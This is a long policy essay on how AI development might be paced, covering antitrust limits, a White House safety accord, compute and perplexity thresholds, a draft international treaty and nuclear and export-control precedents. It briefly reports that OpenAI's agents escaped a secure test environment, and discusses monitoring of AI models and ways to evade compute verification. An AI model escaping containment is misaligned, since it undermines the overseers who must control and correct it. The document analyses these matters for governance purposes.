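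US law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a sufficient defense. The biologists of 1974 did not face this problem because they were not selling competing products. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group cannot defend such a rule by arguing that competition is harmful. The case for a private agreement to slow AI is uncomfortably similar, because it also relies on the claim that competition is dangerous.

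The subscribers still have to prove an agreement existed. Executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily promised each other anything, and companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently. The subscribers accept that AI companies can ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to private deals between profit-making companies, a worry many supporters of regulation share.

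Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both could be right, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, while two companies that agree to delay take a much larger legal risk.

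According to Law360, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Limiting the exemption to published agreements that a regulator had approved and could cancel could address part of that objection. Without an exemption, companies that negotiate a slowdown among themselves could face large antitrust damages, which makes restraint harder to coordinate.

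### The White House accord

On September 29 the administration offered the companies a different kind of agreement. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

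1. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company would check that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator would check them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the results and make sure that managers fix any problems.

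The layers cover both training and release, which is more than many of the state laws cover. But none of them limits how fast a company may develop new models, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

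The NIH guidelines of 1976 were not a law either, but a university that ignored them risked losing funding it needed, while a company that ignores the accord risks some embarrassment. The signers also agreed, only weeks after the antitrust suit, to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's approval would not necessarily protect them if they used those meetings to discuss how fast to develop AI. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the companies no immunity.

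### Looking for a sharp line

Berg's group could name the experiments it wanted scientists to postpone. It is hard to do the same for AI, because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better pre-training lowers perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specified milestone.

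A limit on pre-training perplexity is the most concrete restriction yet proposed that companies could adopt themselves. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project support it but prefer other measures. A company could cheat by making its model look worse than it is. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Cheating would also be hard to define if a company changed how it divides text into pieces or what it trains the model to predict.

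The limit would also leave post-training unrestricted. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers. Companies could also keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them, and capabilities could jump if one company then broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on those methods too, but a limit on research is much harder to check than the score of a finished model. Pachocki's proposal also does not name anyone to judge whether a company has exceeded the limit.

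The limits the biologists set also had gaps, and the biologists revised them repeatedly. But nobody in 1974 stood to earn billions of dollars by finding a gap before the next revision.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has gone furthest in slowing down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, because it first wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

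Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so it was accepting a delay just as it gained public shareholders. The headline of a later version, *Anthropic CEO details AI training delay as OpenAI echoes calls for guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), reports OpenAI's support for rules, which is a smaller commitment than postponing a training run. OpenAI had also stopped some of its own work by then. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI was responding to an accident, whereas Anthropic says it delayed training before one happened.

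The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate depends crucially on the assumption that other research and development continues during the delay. Staff can still improve algorithms, run experiments and post-train existing models, and the large run can use what they learned when it begins.

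The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model in building later ones. A simplified calculation, separate from the group's own modeling, shows why this loss might amount to only a few days of progress. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one. If the company uses the current model for another 42 days, it loses 6 percent of 42 days of progress, or about two and a half days. It would lose all 42 days of progress if it stopped research entirely for that period.

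The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a larger modeled effect than a delay three times as long. The wait would apply to each new frontier model, and each wait would set research back more as models contributed more to it. Lifland estimates that the rule will delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid automation.

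The estimate of two to three days would be too low if progress depended heavily on new pre-training runs. Pachocki's own data show pre-training improving remarkably fast over the past year, which suggests that the runs matter. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for waiting. If the company uses the time to prevent a rival from stealing its weights, the delay could be valuable even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's "very substantial" is therefore not directly comparable to the forecasters' few days, because he was talking about a company's position in a race and they were estimating the pace of research.

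Outsiders cannot yet tell how real the delay is. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Embedded evaluators could help settle this by comparing the planned and actual dates of training runs, and the number of chips each kind of research used before and during the delay.

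Some people still see company agreements as the best hope because they expect little time for anything else. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) lists persuading companies to slow sharply or pause without government involvement as one of the most promising approaches for the next 6 to 12 months.

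The companies have not yet faced the test that Joliot-Curie failed in 1939. It would come if a rival released a much better model while Anthropic was holding off training because its security was still not good enough. A company that kept waiting would give others a reason to trust its next promise. If it started training anyway, any later agreement would probably need outside enforcement.

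## Can rival states pause together and check each other?

Companies that distrust each other can ask a government to hold them all to the same limit, but rival governments have no higher authority to ask. An agreement between them therefore depends on verification, which is each side's ability to check that the other is complying. Rivals have tried this for longest with limits on nuclear testing. Those limits resemble the proposed limits on AI training because both restrict the large experiments that show developers whether a new design works.

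### A moratorium with no inspectors

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They proposed 160 to 170 land stations and about 10 ships, which they thought would catch most explosions above 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Treaty talks opened on October 31, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. But the three countries never built the stations, and they had signed no agreement requiring them to continue the pause.

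The moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Soviet leaders cited the French tests and tension over Berlin when they resumed testing on September 1, 1961. They carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did. The 178 tests in 1962 were the most in any year. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

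Weapons laboratories kept designing bombs during the moratorium, and physicists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The moratorium delayed only full-scale tests, so both sides had a backlog of designs ready when it ended. AI researchers could build up a similar backlog during a moratorium that covered only large training runs.

### Testing moves underground

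The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, using aircraft that collected radioactive debris and satellites that detected flashes. Underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors resembled earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground testing legal.

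The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow weapons development. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. This is the closest precedent for a compute threshold, since it allowed an activity up to a measured size. The cap made it harder to develop very large warheads, but designers could test a bomb at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. The American B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983, had a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, eight times the cap.

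Checking the cap meant estimating a bomb's yield from its seismic waves. Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test measured about 0.35 higher than a Nevada test of the same yield. Analysts who ignored the difference would have overestimated Soviet yields by a factor of almost three (10<sup>0.35/0.8</sup>) and mistaken a legal 150-kiloton test for an illegal one of about 400 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the cap.

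That same year, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave them a known yield to calibrate their instruments against. The cap and on-site measurement finally came into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Inspectors had already gained access to missile sites by then. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections, including a continuous watch on the gate of a missile factory in each country. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them, without entering the factory or seeing its other secrets. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

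This worked well partly because missiles are big and easy to count. The inspections ended in 2001 as planned, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### From explosions to simulations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, with more than 300 stations and laboratories that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. But on-site inspections cannot start until the treaty enters into force.

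By 1996 the established nuclear powers had stopped testing and turned to simulation. American laboratories now combine supercomputers and powerful lasers with data from more than 1,000 past tests, mostly to keep existing designs working. China had carried out only 45 tests, so the halt gave the United States a lasting advantage in data. The halt also made it harder for newcomers to develop a reliable hydrogen bomb.

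North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device in this century, but other countries' restraint looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 a US official accused China of muffling a small test in 2020 to hide it. Experiments in Mississippi in the 1960s showed that setting off a bomb in a large cavity can shrink its seismic signal about seventyfold. China denied the accusation, and the organization that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a test.

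### What carries over to AI

Each part of the test-ban system has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Nuclear testing | AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive yield | Training compute | A kiloton does the same damage every year, while better algorithms get more capability from the same compute |
| Seismic stations | Chip tracking and data center monitoring | Satellites can see a large data center but not what its chips are computing |
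| Underground or muffled tests | Training on hidden chips, or across many small clusters | Small clusters can look like ordinary computing |
| Inspectors at missile factories | Inspectors at chip factories | A chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do |
| Simulation of warheads | Algorithm research and post-training | Simulation mainly preserves old weapons, while this work can produce more capable AI |

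The last row matters most for how much a pause would achieve. Research continues even without new training runs, which is also why forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### A draft treaty, article by article

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have written the most detailed proposal for applying these precedents to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

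| Article | Main rule | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|
| I | No country develops superintelligence, or permits it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| II and IV | Ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and monitor it above 10<sup>22</sup> | The 150-kiloton cap |
| III | The US and China form a council that decides by consensus | The nuclear agency's board |
| V | Move all but the smallest chip clusters to declared sites within 120 days | Lists of missile sites |
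| VI | Track new chips from the factory | Inspectors at missile factories |
| VII | Check what the chips are doing | More than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites |
| VIII | Restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or defeats monitoring | US nuclear secrecy law |
| IX | Interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations | Jobs program for former Soviet weapons scientists |
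| X | Share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XI | Answer a complaint within five days | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Permit sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Attacks on Iran's nuclear program |
| XIII and XIV | Test permitted models, and review the treaty every three years | Shared missile-test data, and treaty review conferences |

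The training limit is low enough that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. For a run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would also ban using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to post-train older models, since many of their weights are already public.

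Countries would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

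A cheater could therefore try to link small clusters. A hundred permitted clusters working together would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week if the slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency. In practice they would reduce it a good deal, but Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, warns that better methods of distributed training could shrink the loss. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheater might evade both.

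Training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables in a declared data center would let a company serve its customers but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military data centers are harder to check, because neither government will want its rival's inspectors inside.

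A serious weakness of the treaty is that the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own suspicious sites. An inspection would need the council's consensus, and those two countries would be the council's only initial members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours, though no country has ever requested one. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by letting each power use its own spies and satellites, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

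The most drastic provision, Article XII, would let any party sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. The draft's commentary argues that spelling this out makes the threat more effective and harder to misuse. The threat would be credible against a small country with an illegal data center. It would be less credible against China or the United States, the two countries whose compliance matters most, because carrying it out would mean attacking a nuclear power.

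According to the commentary, past treaties show that such measures are possible but not that they would work for AI, and the political will for them does not yet exist.

### How a threshold wears away

A compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve, whereas the 150-kiloton cap needed no adjustment because a bomb of that size is as powerful today as it was in 1974. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an estimate used in the draft treaty, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years (10<sup>26</sup> divided by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243). Training a model with that capability would then be legal under the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, unless the council had lowered the limit.

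If a capability needs *C* operations now, the limit is *T*, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed will fall to the limit after log(*C*/*T*)/log *r* years. Barnett's estimates of *r* run from 3 to 60. The table adds a slower rate to show what successful restrictions on research might achieve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10<sup>26</sup> capability falls below the ban | Time until it also escapes monitoring |
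|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 8 years |
| 60-fold | 13 months | 27 months |

Hidden hardware gets more dangerous at the same rate. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after five years the same chips could match the capability of a model trained with that much compute today in about ten months.

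The council could keep lowering the limit, but to offset five years of improvement it would have to cut it from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Sixteen chips can perform that many operations in three days, so inspectors would soon be supervising universities and small businesses. The technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep it.

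This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. It puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Barnett points out that tracking staff would no longer be enough once AI systems could do the research themselves.

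Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve during a pause, because the historical rates come from years when researchers could try their ideas in ever-larger experiments. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. Another commenter expected researchers to find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what they may publish.

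### Plan A allows more growth

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, starts much like the draft treaty. The United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure and, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the whole world would temporarily stop new training runs. The two countries would then move their chips to data centers that each side could audit, and they would control the supply of new chips.

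After that, Scher and colleagues would hold AI near its present level, while Plan A would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities for both countries at the same time. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies' AI systems would reach the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s. The companies would stop there and use those systems, in heavily guarded data centers, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

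Alexander would not wait longer, mainly because he thinks the deal would probably collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long pause would also give cheaters more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

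Scher and colleagues worry more about the number of hidden chips than about their share. Suppose a country owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s. The missing 1.5 percent would be 75,000 chips, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 16 days at the efficiency assumed in the earlier examples. Such a project would be tolerable under Plan A because the public projects would stay well ahead of it, but under a long freeze the hidden project could become the most advanced in the world.

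Plan A also tries to make openly breaking the agreement less rewarding. As *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. The countries could also build data centers in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. But a kill switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and either country might fear the other would use it in an unrelated crisis.

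Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. The quarrel over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests supports him, since both sides had good seismometers and still disagreed about the rock under the test site. Friedman adds that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to develop.

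*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the scenario has no procedure for making decisions. The two governments could see each other's compute but would not have agreed on who decides when to raise the limits. The draft treaty does have such a procedure, but it gives each power a veto. Under a freeze, a deadlock leaves the limits where they are, but under Plan A, one country could want to move on while the other refuses, which is when a deal is most likely to break.

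### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from either plan. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments did not even use the same name for the subject, with the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council an "AI" one. An official Chinese statement called the talks an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

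US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

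The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on a hotline first, in June 1963, and signed the nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for almost five years, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI training.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be very hard to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), researchers led by Ben Harack at Oxford describe workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, even on pessimistic assumptions. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, because few armed forces would let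 a rival examine their weapons. Rules on large data centers would be easier to verify, but neither leader has proposed any.

Wider efforts have produced promises but no limits on AI. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline is ambitious even for a much weaker agreement than the comprehensive nuclear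 test ban, which has still not entered into force after 30 years.

China also has reason to distrust pacing as its American supporters describe it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Amodei would limit how far democracies slow down because he sees a need to stay ahead of China, and that he considers higher forms of global agreement unlikely. China would gain little from accepting a limit designed to keep it in second place. Alexander thinks China might accept Plan A because an enforced tie is better than losing. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in such a tie, which makes it harder to persuade American leaders to accept the deal.

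American and Chinese scientists could test how well verification works before their governments agree on any limit. As in 1988, each side would give the other a known case to measure. For example, each country could hide a large training run among the ordinary work of one of its own data centers and see whether the other's inspectors found it. They could repeat the trial with chips left off a declared inventory, or with training spread across small clusters. The two governments already plan to exchange testing methods, so they could propose such a trial through their existing dialogue.

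## Can export controls slow AI, or only a rival?

Unlike a pause between rivals, an export control needs only the suppliers to agree. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet bloc a long list of goods, and computers were among the goods they argued about most. Their record shows how far suppliers can hold back one country. It shows much less about slowing a technology everywhere, because the allies never tried to hold back their own industries.

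### A committee without a treaty

The allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. It started with seven members and grew to include Japan and most of NATO. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Members agreed to follow its unanimous decisions.

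The members of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by mid-1958. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government, which could ask the committee for an exception. Every member had to consent, and they usually did. In 1977 the committee turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American companies also made many of the requests, because they led the world in computers. From 1973 to 1977, computers made up half to two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions.

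Each country's customs officers and courts enforced the controls. The United States tried to make up for lax allies by requiring foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American goods. Most allies saw this as an insult to their sovereignty and refused to help. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* identified sales through non-member countries as the system's weakest point, because few members checked what happened to goods after they arrived there.

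### Computers outgrow the limits

In 1977 the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million supercomputer, the Cyber 76, which the Soviet Union had spent three years trying to buy, Time reported. The committee set performance limits for less powerful machines, and its members argued for ten years over where to set those limits, until a compromise in the mid-1980s took the weaker computers off the list.

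Any fixed limit on computer speed soon covered ordinary machines. Around 1990, US officials still applied their supercomputer rules to anything that could perform 100 million calculations a second. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) predicted that desktop computers would pass that speed within the year, which would raise the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Officials were already stretched, and one US customs officer had told an earlier panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

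In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the general limit on computer exports from 12.5 million to 194 million theoretical operations per second, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a later increase, from 85 billion to 190 billion, for sales to countries such as China and Russia. The limits rose because they were meant to keep buyers behind the United States, whose own computers kept improving. A compute threshold in an agreed pause has to fall, because it is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability.

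Buyers could also connect several legal machines. An earlier GAO report, *Export Controls*, concluded that limits on single computers were ineffective for this reason.

The subpanel sorted computers by how easily officials could track them. Supercomputers were large, had serial numbers, and needed years of service from the few companies that made them. Personal computers were cheap, small and available from many sellers, so the subpanel thought controlling them was hopeless. AI chips fall between the two. Nvidia makes them by the million and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase, but a cluster of 100,000 is easier to find than any supercomputer of the 1980s.

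### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The committee's most famous failure was a sale its members never had a chance to veto. From 1982 to 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, with controllers supplied by Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The machines could shape the complicated blades of quiet submarine propellers, and CoCom's rules forbade their sale, but the export papers described a simpler model that the rules allowed.

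An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first believed its denial. The case became public only in 1987, about four years after the first machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned.

The scandal made cheating riskier. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying from the parent companies, with some exceptions. A company that cheated now risked losing its American sales as well as paying a modest fine at home.

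It is less clear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because Americans spying for the Soviets had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. Once the machines were installed, penalties could not get them back.

### What held back Soviet computing

By the mid-1980s, Western experts generally thought Soviet information technology was five to ten years or more behind, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. In 1977, *Time* magazine had put the gap at three to ten years. The embargo had therefore not obviously failed, though it may not have caused the gap.

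*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) attributes much of the Soviet lag in computing to Soviet choices. In 1951 the Soviet Union had a working electronic computer that could store its own program, only two years after Britain's first. But Soviet planners then saw little need for machines that handled business records, which became the main market in the West. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of one family between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of a comparable family in about 15 years.

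The planning system also wasted the computers it had. Production targets counted processors, so factories neglected printers, disk drives and repairs. A replacement part that took hours or days to arrive in the United States could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its machines for three hours a day when the norm was fifteen, and a computer at one of its branches had stood idle for several years. The government also limited its scientists' travel, which kept them from learning from foreign colleagues. With these problems, the Soviet Union would have lagged even if it could have bought every computer it wanted.

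The embargo still had some effect. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 report, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it obtained illegally. Soviet documents leaked to French intelligence showed that its collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year, though 70 percent of the Western items they obtained were under some form of export control. The panel concluded that controls raised costs and caused delays but rarely stopped a determined buyer completely.

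The embargo probably mattered most for the machines that make components. The National Academies' subpanel found that by 1991 the Soviet Union could no longer make chips good enough to keep copying Western computers. The subpanel wanted most computers to come off the control list after a few years, but not manufacturing equipment, which stays useful much longer and lets a country build its own industry.

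*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, argues that imports have lasting effects only if the buyer can absorb, spread and build on them. The Soviet Union was bad at all three. Marks (2023) points out that it also made the embargo easier to enforce by isolating itself from Western trade. China is far better at using imported technology and trades with almost everyone, so the Soviet Union's technological lag is a poor guide to how far chip controls will set China back.

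### The price of the embargo

Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, an appendix to the 1987 report, put the cost of the controls to the U.S. economy at $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2 percent of output. Of this, $7.3 billion came from lost exports, which he estimated had also eliminated 188,000 jobs. With knock-on effects, the estimated loss was $17.1 billion.

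Only $1.4 billion of the lost sales would have gone to the Soviet bloc and China. The other $5.9 billion would have gone to friendly countries, whose companies could avoid American paperwork by buying elsewhere. Finan found that these losses were concentrated in goods of low or medium military importance, where controls did the least good.

Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for the controls, denounced the report. Finan thought his figure was low because it left out long-term damage. But the Congressional Research Service (2000) noted that lost sales usually overstate the true loss, because an economy can use the same workers and materials to make something else. No one has a comparably detailed estimate of the benefits. In a 1985 study, the Defense Department claimed that approving a sample of rejected sales would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year,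 but it didn't check whether the Soviets could have bought the goods elsewhere or made use of them.

### Wassenaar

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps shared lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, but each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. A member that refuses a sale can tell the others, but it cannot stop them from selling the buyer something similar, though it may learn of the sale later.

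Russia, once the main target of Western export controls, is a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Every member must agree to changes in the arrangement's control lists, so Russia can block new controls on technologies it wants. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have instead put matching controls into their own national laws. China is not a member of the arrangement.

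| | CoCom | Wassenaar | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a sale | Every member | The exporting country | The United States for most AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan for their own machines |
| Main target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country | China |
| Is the target a member? | No | Russia is | No |
| Who can block new controls | Any member | Any member, including Russia | Nobody, but each supplier decides what it will control |

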